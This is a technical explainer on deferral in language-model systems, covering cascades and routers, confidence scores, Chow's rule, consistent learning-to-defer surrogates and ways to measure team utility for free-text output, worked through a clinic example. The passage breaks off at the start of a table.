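# Deferral objectives for language models and model cascades

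## What does it mean for a language model to defer?

In machine learning, deferral means passing all or part of a query from one model to another model or to a person. Engineers build it into systems of language models because small models are cheap to run but often wrong, while the large models and people who could correct them are expensive. A deferral objective is the loss, reward or measure of success that determines which queries the small model keeps.

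Suppose a patient asks a clinic's online assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The assistant runs on a small model, which may simply answer. It may instead defer by passing the question to a nurse or to a large model, which costs more per word but makes fewer mistakes. Whoever receives the question, human or machine, is usually called the expert. The assistant may also ask "Which tablets do you take?", which is sensible because ibuprofen interacts with some blood pressure drugs more than with others. Or it may reply that it cannot advise on medicines. Declining without naming another answerer is called abstention, though older papers often use "rejection" for both abstention and deferral. The clinic pays for each deferral, but it may never learn the consequences of an abstention, which leaves the patient's question unanswered.

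### Cascades and routers

A system can decide to defer before or after the small model answers. A router picks a model from the query alone. A cascade runs the small model first, inspects its answer, and passes the query on if the answer looks poor. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, explain that a router can't change its choice, while a cascade can move on to another model but has to run every model in the chain up to the one whose answer it accepts, even when the query is plainly too hard for the earlier ones. A router therefore has to predict how well each model will answer, and a cascade has to judge an answer it already has. Dekoninck and colleagues identify the accuracy of these estimates as the critical factor in whether either design works.

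The same split existed before language models. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a rejector that filters inputs before they reach the predictor from one that uses the predictor's output. The filter saves computation, but it often rejects the wrong cases because it has no information about where the predictor makes mistakes.

A cascade pays for the small model every time. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) writes the cost of one query as

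$$C = C_w + C_d + \mathbb{1}_{\text{reject}}\, C_s$$

where $C_w$ is the price of the weaker model, $C_d$ the price of making the decision, $C_s$ the price of the stronger model, and the indicator is 1 if the system rejects the first answer and 0 otherwise. Say the small model costs 1, the large one 20, and the decision is free. A cascade that defers 30% of its queries then costs 7 per query on average, against 20 for sending everything to the large model. It loses money only if it defers more than 95% of them. With a "small" model that costs 10, the break-even point drops to 50%.

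### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Nothing in this loop checks whether the answer is true. A deferring system therefore needs a confidence score, a number computed from the model or its output that is used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, and a threshold below which it defers or declines.

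The score that needs the least computation uses the token probabilities, which the model already produces as it generates the answer. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, and fifty tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.08. Since length alone doesn't make an answer less likely to be right, designers often average the logarithms instead. Exponentiating that average gives 0.95 for the fifty-token answer. Even with averaging, the score still measures the probability of a particular wording, and answers with the same meaning, such as "No, don't" and "Better not" as advice to the patient, split the probability between them.

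Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids that problem. Because sampling is random, the same question can yield different answers. If eight out of ten answers agree, the score is 0.8. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) measures agreement this way across several responses from one small model. Counting matching answers is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but free text requires a way to judge whether two differently worded answers agree. A model that makes the same mistake ten times also gets a perfect score. Ten samples also cost ten times as much as one, which in the example above raises the small model's price from 1 to 10 and lowers the break-even point from 95% to 50%.

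The third source is the confidence a model states when prompted to follow its answer with a number between 0 and 1. This uses only a few extra tokens and works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. But the number is generated text, and there is no reason to expect it to reflect how likely the answer is to be correct unless the model has been trained for that. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models are often overconfident after reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness.

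### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

Selective prediction means answering only the queries on which the model is confident enough. Two numbers describe the result, and both definitions appear in El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the model keeps query $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

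$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. Coverage is the share of queries the model answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on that share. If the clinic's assistant receives 1,000 questions, keeps 700 and gets 35 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.7 and its selective risk 0.05. A higher threshold usually lowers both, and a plot of one against the other is the risk-coverage curve.

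Neither number measures how well the other 300 questions are answered. If the nurse gets 60 of them wrong, the clinic sends out 95 wrong answers in total, but the selective risk is still 0.05. A fuller measure is team utility, which is the value of the final result minus the costs of every model and person involved.

Choosing a threshold by team utility requires assigning a loss to each outcome. The method goes back to Chow (1957), a paper on character recognition that weighted errors, rejections and correct readings and sought the system with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the clinic loses 10 from a wrong answer, nothing from a right answer, and 2 from a review by a nurse who never errs. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, sending it out has an expected loss of $10p$, while a review always has a loss of 2. The two are equal at $p = 0.2$, so the assistant should answer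 when $p$ is below 0.2 and defer when it is above, which is the same as a confidence threshold of 0.8. This is Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

If the nurse is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from a review is 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3, and the cut-off rises to 0.3. The model now answers a question with a 25% chance of error instead of deferring it to the nurse. More generally, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove in *Predict Responsibly* that a decision-maker with the same expected loss on every case only adds a constant to the penalty for deferring, so the problem remains an ordinary rejection problem.

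The nurse's chance of error may not be the same on every question. If it is $q(x)$ on question $x$ and the model's is $p(x)$, the assistant should defer when $10p(x) > 2 + 10q(x)$, that is, when the model's chance of error exceeds the nurse's by more than 0.2. No threshold on $p$ alone can do this if $q$ varies separately from $p$. Madras and colleagues describe a melanoma detector that is very inaccurate on non-pigmented melanoma. A confidence threshold sends all such cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain guess.

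Sometimes there is no sensible way to put a number on the harm of deferring, such as leaving a patient without an answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's set-up with two that don't need such a number. One caps the selective risk and maximises coverage, and the other fixes a minimum coverage and minimises the selective risk. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of strategy. The system ranks the cases by expected loss, answers those below a cut-off, and if necessary decides at random, with a set probability, for cases exactly on it. The three strategies differ only in the cut-off. So a nurse with time for 50 reviews a day should get the 50 questions on which the model is most likely to be wrong.

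For the nurse with 50 slots, only the ranking of the confidence scores matters. Luo and colleagues argue that a calibrated score, one where answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective prediction. A model that is right on 70% of all questions and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help choose among the answers. When errors and abstentions have set costs, the scale of the score matters too, but only around the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if abstaining costs 0.2 times as much as an error, it is enough to know whether the probability of being right exceeds 0.8. The model should answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

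Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a 2000 argument by Fumera and colleagues that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are estimates that contain errors. Every confidence score for a language model is such an estimate.

### From the reject option to language model cascades

For decades after Chow, most work on the reject option added a rejection mechanism to a particular kind of classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case, which are that it is ambiguous or that it is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule accounts for ambiguity but not novelty, because it assumes the designer already knows all the probabilities.

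El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach from a finite sample. They worked in a noise-free setting, where some classifier in the family gets every label right, and concentrated on the extreme case of zero errors. Their strategy takes every classifier in the family that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can have larger coverage, and they note that theirs is not a threshold on a soft score. However, for linear classifiers, there are data distributions on which any zero-risk learner must reject every input. This setting is very different from that of language models, but it shows that thresholding, the common heuristic, is not always optimal.

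Madras and colleagues then took the second decision-maker into account. Learning to defer means training a deferral rule, and sometimes the model with it, on the combined loss of the model and that decision-maker. They tested a post-hoc rule, fitted after training without changing the model, that set two thresholds on a classifier's output and sent everything between them to the decision-maker. They also tested joint training, in which the predictor and the deferral rule were trained together by gradient descent. There the rule saw the input as well as the predictor's output, since the decision-maker's mistakes may follow a different pattern from the model's. Deferring models improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. However, the decision-makers were simulated, because real records of decisions were hard to get.

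In work on commercial language models, the expert became a more expensive model and the aim became saving money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared 12 models from five providers at March 2023 prices, when an input token cost 150 times as much on GPT-4 as on the small model GPT-J. Its cascade calls up to three models in turn. After each call, a small separate network, trained on labelled examples, takes the query and the answer and scores how likely the answer is to be right. The cascade returns the answer if the score clears that model's threshold and otherwise calls the next model. A search over training data picks the models, order and thresholds that give the most correct answers within an average budget per query. This is a post-hoc rule because it leaves the language models unchanged.

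To classify the direction of the gold price from financial headlines, the search selected a cascade of GPT-J, then J1-L, then GPT-4. The cascade accepted GPT-J's answer only if it scored above 0.96, but accepted J1-L's if it scored above 0.37. Chow's arithmetic probably explains much of the gap, since rejecting GPT-J's answer means paying for another cheap model, while rejecting J1-L's means paying for GPT-4. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because on about 6% of the headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right.

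The usually quoted 98% saving is for merely matching GPT-4 on the same headlines. On the other two datasets, matching the best single model saved 73% (legal sentences) and 59% (reading comprehension). The savings depend on 2023 prices and on labelled examples that resemble the later queries, a condition that Chen and colleagues state. All three tasks also had reference answers to mark against. A clinic's reply about ibuprofen can describe the interaction correctly but omit the warning about kidneys, and it is not obvious what score a scorer should learn to give it.

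The remaining questions are whether training a model for the whole system's performance works better than putting a threshold on its confidence, and what that performance means when the output is free text.

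## What loss does a deferring system minimise?

On each query, a deferring system has one of two losses. If the small model keeps the query, the loss is whatever its mistakes cost. If it defers, the loss is whatever the expert's mistakes cost, plus the expert's fee. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formalise this for classification, where every answer is one of $K$ labels. If each error counts as 1, the loss is

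$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}_{h(x)\neq y}\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=0} + (\mathbb{1}_{m\neq y} + c)\,\mathbb{1}_{r(x)=1}\big]$$

where $h(x)$ is the small model's label for query $x$, $y$ the correct label, $m$ the expert's label and $c$ the fee. The deferral rule $r(x)$ is 1 to defer and 0 to keep, so only one of the two indicator terms counts on any query.

Suppose the clinic's assistant only has to label drug combinations "safe" or "unsafe". The clinic's losses of 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for a review become 1 and 0.2 on this scale. The assistant answers three questions, gets one wrong, and defers a fourth to a nurse, who answers correctly. The total loss is 1.2, or 0.3 per question. If the nurse had also been wrong, the loss on the fourth question alone would have been 1.2.

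### The optimal rule

The system can decide each query separately, so the lowest average loss comes from taking the cheaper option every time. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the probability that $y$ is the correct label for $x$. A model that keeps the query does best by giving the most probable label, which has an expected loss of $1 - \max_y \eta_y(x)$. Deferring has an expected loss of $P(m \neq y \mid x) + c$. The optimal rule therefore defers when

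$$P(m\neq y\mid x) + c \;<\; 1-\max_y \eta_y(x).$$

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for an expert that charges no fee. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) gives the version with a fee. If the expert has the same expected loss on every query, the deferral rule is Chow's rule.

Sometimes the expert's time limits deferral, rather than a fee. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that a system with a cap on its share of deferrals should defer the queries where the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by the most. If a nurse can review 50 questions a day and her error rate varies between questions, she may therefore not be sent the 50 that the model is most likely to get wrong.

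### A loss that gradient descent can follow

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss usually provides no such direction. Suppose the correct label, "unsafe", scores 2.0 and "safe" scores 2.3. Raising the score for "unsafe" to 2.1 brings the model closer to the correct answer, but it still answers "safe" and the loss is still 1. The loss jumps when one score overtakes another and is constant otherwise.

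Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss that falls as the scores improve. For classification this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the example, cross-entropy falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for any sequence of models, the expected deferral loss approaches its minimum whenever the expected surrogate loss does. Some plausible surrogates fail this test. Mozannar and Sontag extended the joint loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels and proved that this extension is inconsistent. When they trained with it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss fell to zero while the expert's stayed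 constant, so keeping the query always appeared to give the lower loss.

Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one extra class, written $\bot$. The network produces $K+1$ scores, softmax turns them into probabilities $p$, and the loss on one example is

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}_{m=y}\,\log p_\bot .$$

The first term raises the probability of the correct label. The second raises the probability of deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right. In use, the system takes the option with the highest score.

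To see why this is consistent, average the loss over everything that could happen on a given $x$. Label $y$ then has weight $\eta_y(x)$, and deferring has weight $a(x) = P(m=y\mid x)$, the expert's chance of being right. A weighted sum of negative logarithms is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. Since the weights add up to $1 + a(x)$, the best outputs are

$$p_y = \frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+a(x)}, \qquad p_\bot = \frac{a(x)}{1+a(x)} .$$

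The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the highest score exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label is. This is the optimal rule when there is no fee for deferring. If "unsafe" has probability 0.7, "safe" has 0.3 and the nurse is right with probability 0.9, the outputs for "unsafe", "safe" and "defer" are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the question goes to the nurse. The method needs only one extra output and a record of whether the expert was right on each training example. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) generalised the construction to any consistent multiclass loss.

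### When the small model is limited

Bayes-consistency assumes that training can search over all possible functions. In that case, there is no reason to adapt the small model to the expert, because the best label is the most probable one regardless of the expert. Joint training can improve the small model's own answers only if the model's capacity or training data is limited.

Mozannar and Sontag give an example with a linear classifier, which can only separate labels with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions). The data contain two groups, and the expert labels the larger one perfectly. A classifier trained on all the data ends up with a line that fits neither group well, whereas one trained to work with the expert can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

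In 200 simulations of a similar set-up, team training beat a separately trained classifier by 6.4 percentage points on average. It did so with a variant of the consistent surrogate that drops the label term on every example the expert gets right, so the classifier isn't trained to label those examples. The consistent surrogate itself only matched the separately trained classifier. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate will suit a small model.

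Another guarantee, realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistency, concerns the set $\mathcal{H}$ of models that the chosen architecture can represent. A surrogate has this property if, whenever some model in $\mathcal{H}$ has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within $\mathcal{H}$ also gives zero deferral loss. The extra-class surrogate lacks this property. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposed a surrogate that has it but left open whether that surrogate was also Bayes-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looked for surrogates with both properties.

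Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that this search succeeded for one expert, and they extend the guarantees to several. Their deferral loss is 1 for a wrong label and $c_j(x,y)$ for deferring to expert $j$. In their single-stage setting, the predictor and the deferral rule are trained together. In the two-stage setting, the predictor is already trained and is treated as one of the experts, so only the rule for choosing among them is learned.

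For the single-stage setting, they replace the logarithm with other decreasing functions $\Psi$ of the probability and prove realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistency under mild conditions. With two or more experts, these conditions rule out the logarithm because it is unbounded as the probability approaches zero. For $\Psi(u) = 1-u$, they also prove an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound, which limits the gap between a model's deferral loss and the best deferral loss in $\mathcal{H}$. The limit depends on the corresponding gap in surrogate loss and a correction for the limits of $\mathcal{H}$.

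This surrogate's slope with respect to the correct label's score is proportional to that label's probability, so gradient descent gets almost no signal from an example on which the model is confidently wrong. The realizable guarantee is of little use for a system with fees, since any system that ever incurs one has a loss above zero.

### Reading the expert's accuracy from the "defer" score

A clinic may want to know how likely the nurse is to be right, as well as whether to ask her. Solving $p_\bot = a/(1+a)$ for $a$ gives the estimate $p_\bot/(1-p_\bot)$. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that softmax allows $p_\bot$ to exceed one half, which makes the estimate larger than 1 (for example, 1.5, or 150%, at $p_\bot = 0.6$).

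Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. The system can still make the right decisions, because they depend only on which score is highest, but the estimate is useless as a probability. Capping the estimates at 1 left an expected calibration error (the average gap between the estimated probability and how often the expert was right) of 7.58%.

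Their repair, called one-vs-all, turns the $K+1$ options into separate yes-or-no questions. Each score $g$ passes through its own sigmoid, $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The part of the loss that concerns deferral becomes

$$-\mathbb{1}_{m=y}\log \sigma(g_\bot) - \mathbb{1}_{m\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\bot)\big),$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy for the question "is the expert right?". So $\sigma(g_\bot)$ estimates the expert's accuracy directly. The calibration error fell to 3.01%, and the new surrogate is also Bayes-consistent. The price is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

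### Joint training, post-hoc rules and underfitting

Narasimhan and colleagues found that when there is a fee for using the expert, joint training can do worse than a post-hoc rule, which leaves the trained model unchanged.

The trouble comes from how the extra-class surrogate weights its options. In the version that Narasimhan and colleagues analyse, an option's weight is the worst possible loss minus the option's own loss. The worst loss is $1+c$, from deferring to an expert who is wrong, so that option has weight 0. Deferring to an expert who is right incurs only the fee $c$ and has weight 1. The correct label has no loss, so its weight is $1+c$. A wrong label has a loss of 1, so every wrong label has weight $c$. Training with a fee therefore makes the network put some probability on wrong labels, an effect called label smoothing.

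If the correct label is certain and the expert is wrong, the best output gives the correct label a probability of $(1+c)/(1+Kc)$ and every other label $c/(1+Kc)$. With $K = 100$ labels and a fee of $c = 0.1$, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.009. The correct label still ranks first, so the surrogate remains consistent. But with limited data, a small error in the scores can rank a wrong label first. The model then underfits, performing poorly even on its training examples. When Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small image network on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, with a larger network as the expert, its training accuracy fell significantly as the fee rose. Mozannar and Sontag's original weighting avoids the smoothing where the expert is right, but not where the expert is wrong. One-vs-all training underfits in a similar way once it includes a fee.

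Narasimhan and colleagues propose two post-hoc remedies:

- **Threshold correction** estimates the label probabilities $\pi_y(x)$ and the expert's error rate $\varepsilon(x)$, then defers when $1-\max_y \pi_y(x)$ is at least $\varepsilon(x) + c$. The fee enters only after training, so the clinic can change it without retraining anything.
- **Rejector training** first trains the network with no fee and freezes the label scores. It then trains only the deferral score, using the frozen model's errors and the full cost of the expert.

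Both remedies start from a network trained with the expert's record in its loss, so they still take the expert into account during the first stage. They only keep the fee from affecting the label scores.

In tests with an expert trained on only some of the classes, both remedies beat the joint surrogates at most deferral rates on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gains were clearest when the system deferred few images. When the penalty for deferring was high, the jointly trained systems did much worse than an ordinarily trained small model that never deferred. When the expert was instead a larger model trained on all the classes, Chow's rule came close to the post-hoc methods. A language model cascade is probably closer to this second case, because its large model is usually a generalist.

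Joint training can still do better than separate training. With a free expert and only 2,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's joint system reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for two separately trained networks. Errors in the first stage also affect a post-hoc rule. Narasimhan and colleagues' bound on the system's loss grows with the errors in both estimates, and a better deferral rule can't correct a wrong answer that the small model keeps.

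Adding experts can cause underfitting even when consulting them adds no penalty to the loss. The weights in the extra-class surrogate add up to 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With ten experts who are each right 80% of the time, the weights add up to 9, so a label that is 90% certain gets an output of only 0.9/9 = 0.1. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added simulated dog specialists to a system on ImageNet, each strongest on a different set of five breeds. The accuracy of the whole system fell, although the extra specialists should have helped. Their remedy applies the deferral term only to the highest-scoring expert among those who got the example right, so the weights never add up to more than 2.

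### From labels to text

Free text has no finite label set. A 20-token reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is one of about $10^{94}$ strings, and no network can have an output for each. The guarantees also weaken as the number of labels grows. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) proves consistency for training $T$ classifiers and their router together. In the single-stage case, its bound on the system's excess loss is $T(K-1)$ times the excess surrogate loss, where $K$ is the number of labels. For three classifiers and four multiple-choice options the factor is 9, but for free text it is so large that the bound is useless. In the paper's language model experiments, the classifiers take as input an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) of each language model's answer, and joint training fits the classifiers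 and the router, not the pretrained language models.

Each token comes from a finite vocabulary, and *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) defines a deferral loss token by token. But with 50,000 labels and a fee of 0.1, the extra-class surrogate would leave a gap of only 0.0002 between a token that is certain to be correct and its rivals wherever the expert is wrong. Whole replies are also difficult because several can be right at once. "No, take paracetamol" and "Avoid it, paracetamol is safer" may both be good advice, so the probabilities of being right no longer add up to 1, although the derivation of the surrogate requires them to.

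The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{m=y}$ also causes trouble because it tests for an exact match. If the reference answer is "No" and the nurse writes "Better not", the indicator is 0 and the surrogate never learns to defer to her. The loss needs a grade instead, say from 0 for a perfect reply to 1 for a useless one, and designing that grade is a separate problem.

The expert may also be a language model that replies differently each time, so one graded reply is only a noisy estimate of its expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag's theory allows for this because it treats the expert's answer as random. But collecting the data is expensive. With five models and 10,000 training queries, even one reply per model per query means paying for 50,000 replies and their grading. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that consistency analyses generally assume that no budget limits the labels and costs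 available for training.

What survives is the comparison in the optimal rule. If $e_j(x)$ is the reply of answerer $j$, $\psi$ its graded loss and $\beta_j$ its cost, the system should choose

$$j^*(x) = \arg\min_j \; \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(e_j(x),y)\mid x\big] + \beta_j ,$$

where the small model counts as one of the answerers and $y$ is whatever the grader compares the reply with. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines the cost of an expert in this way, as a general prediction loss plus a known fee. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) proves that under a cap on average cost, the best router minimises the expected loss plus the cost times a multiplier. At a multiplier of zero, it picks the model with the lowest expected loss regardless of price.

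Suppose that on the ibuprofen question the small model has an expected graded loss of 0.35 and costs 0.01, the large model has 0.15 and costs 0.10, and the nurse has 0.08 and costs 0.20. The totals are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.28, so the question goes to the large model. If the clinic doubles the weight on graded loss because it decides that bad advice matters twice as much, the totals become 0.71, 0.40 and 0.36, and the question goes to the nurse. Only the weight has changed, so a clinic has to decide how much money a unit of graded loss is worth before it can judge a deferral.

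The router now chooses among answerers instead of answers, so the set of labels is finite again. Surrogates with one score per answerer therefore work, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* proves that one such surrogate, which gives cheaper answerers larger weights, is consistent. But the theorem covers only the router, so it does not guarantee that training the small model to write different text will lower the system's loss, as joint training of a language model cascade would need to do.

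Having either the model or the expert answer alone can also waste information. Pugnana and colleagues construct a task in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct. The model sees one fact and the expert sees the other, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does better. A model that gets the expert's fact as an extra input is always right. In the clinic, the assistant may know every drug interaction but not which tablets the patient takes, while the nurse knows the tablets but not the interaction. The loss then needs a third option, in which the assistant asks the nurse for the name of the tablets, incurs a penalty for asking, and answers the question itself.

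## What counts as a good team result when the output is free text?

So far the clinic's system has decided who answers. Often the person decides instead: the assistant suggests an answer, and the nurse either accepts it or works out her own. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analyse this arrangement for classification. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $\beta$. Accepting the suggestion takes no effort. Solving the case takes effort worth $\lambda$, and the person then gets it right with probability $a$. If the person trusts the model's confidence $p$, this is Chow's rule with an expert whose chance of error is the same on every case, and the person should accept when

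$$p \;\ge\; a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

The expected team utility on a case is then

$$\psi=\begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,p_y-\beta & \text{if the person accepts}\\(1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda & \text{if the person solves}\end{cases}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

The second line doesn't depend on the model, so the model's accuracy on cases the person solves doesn't affect the team's result. If $\beta=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and the person never errs, the confidence threshold for accepting the model's answer is 0.75, and each case the person solves is worth 0.5. Suppose one model is right 74% of the time on every case, and its confidence is always 0.74. The person never accepts its answers, so the team gets 0.5 per case. A second model is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 50% of the time on the rest, with confidence to match. The person accepts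 its answers on the first half, worth 0.9 each, and solves the others. The team then averages 0.7 per case, even though the second model is less accurate overall, at 72.5%.

Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers on this utility. They had to start from classifiers already trained for accuracy, because the utility is constant wherever the person solves the case, so its gradient there is zero. They used four real datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending, one on deaths in hospital) and two types of model. Accuracy fell in all eight combinations and expected utility rose in six, as the theory suggests it might. But empirical utility, which scores each final decision as right or wrong with the same payoffs, fell in all eight.

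The two measures diverge because $\psi$ includes the model's own probabilities. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.8 to 0.95 increases $\psi$, but the person accepts the same answer either way. An exhaustive search over small linear classifiers showed the same mismatch, so poor optimisation doesn't fully explain it. More generally, joint training can improve a loss derived from team utility while making the team's decisions worse.

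### Utility in money or minutes

Someone usually has to read a letter to a patient before accepting it, so a utility for text needs a charge for people's time as well as a grade for quality:

$$U = v\,q - C - \lambda_L L - wM$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the final text from 0 to 1, $v$ is the value of a perfect text, and $C$ is the cost of running the models. $L$ is the waiting time and $M$ is the time that people spend, both in minutes, and $\lambda_L$ and $w$ are their respective prices per minute.

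Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a simpler version in dollars. They subtract the price of generation and set prices for waiting, each error and each abstention, and they assume that every text is either satisfactory or an error. On difficult maths questions, reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, became the better choice once an error cost \$0.01 if waiting was free, or \$10 if waiting cost \$10 a minute.

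A proper count of $M$ includes more than typing time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) includes setup, monitoring, review, correction and waiting for the model in an expert's assisted time, and notes that the total can exceed the time the expert would need alone. A clinic also can't tell from an average saving which letters to hand over. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which 16 developers resolved 246 software issues. The developers took longer on average with AI, but each issue was resolved only once, either with AI or without it, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anything from 3% to 82% of the issues.

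### Five ways to grade the text

$q$ is the hardest term to measure. When a program can verify the facts in a text, the text can be graded on whether those facts are correct. Lijo's test task is a brief on three companies' quarterly results, and a program compares every figure with the companies' filings. This gives an error rate, which is easy to combine with minutes. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the increase in the share of faulty results, which gives the number of minutes each additional faulty result would have to waste to cancel out the time saved.

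Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% of their answers were right. With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% were right. Using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes and added 0.245 errors per task, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. However, a letter about ibuprofen can pass every check for errors and still be so badly organised that the patient misses the warning.

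Pairwise preference covers organisation and tone as well as facts. In *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, OpenAI had professionals compare unlabelled work by a model and an expert on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Combining wins and ties doesn't separate a model that often beats the expert from one that mostly ties. A preference also doesn't measure how much better the winner is, so a letter that loses over a clumsy sentence counts the same as one that loses over a wrong dose. One of two bad letters can still win, and *Joules-to-GDP* cautions that such comparisons establish neither absolute quality nor realised savings.

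Comparisons are also expensive. Each took over an hour in GDPval, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. It is much cheaper to use a judge model, a language model that grades text, often against a written rubric. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That five-point gap is small if the judge's mistakes are random, but not if they are systematic. If a judge's grades are biased towards long answers, a deferral rule trained on them will send queries to the wordiest model. Unlike a comparison, a rubric gives an absolute score, but it isn't obvious how many minutes a rise from 6 to 7 out of 10 is worth.

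The time a person spends editing the draft is already measured in minutes, but a careless reviewer makes the model look good. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same draft with two wrong figures. One checks it against the filings and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes it and finishes in 6.

He tested the effect of excessive trust with a language model as the reviewer, so that he could control the error rate. In one experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time estimates in the prompt, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later damage. The experiment shows why editing time needs an independent audit alongside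 it, though it isn't evidence of how much people would check.

The last candidate is success in the later task, such as whether the patient takes the right medicine. This is closest to what the clinic wants, but the outcome is known late, has many other causes and may be very rare. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that a doctor faces one malpractice suit per 100,000 diagnoses, so a deferral rule trained on lawsuits would have almost no examples to learn from.

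A clinic will probably need at least two of these measures. Editing time tracks the routine work, and an audit of a random sample can find faults that the editors missed.

### From one threshold to two

Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts letters to patients. A clinician takes 2 minutes to review a draft and 10 minutes to write a letter herself, whether she starts from scratch or has rejected a draft. If a bad letter goes out unnoticed, it leads to 40 minutes of later calls and appointments. Generating the draft costs almost nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the draft is good, and suppose for now that review catches every fault.

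| Option | Expected minutes | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
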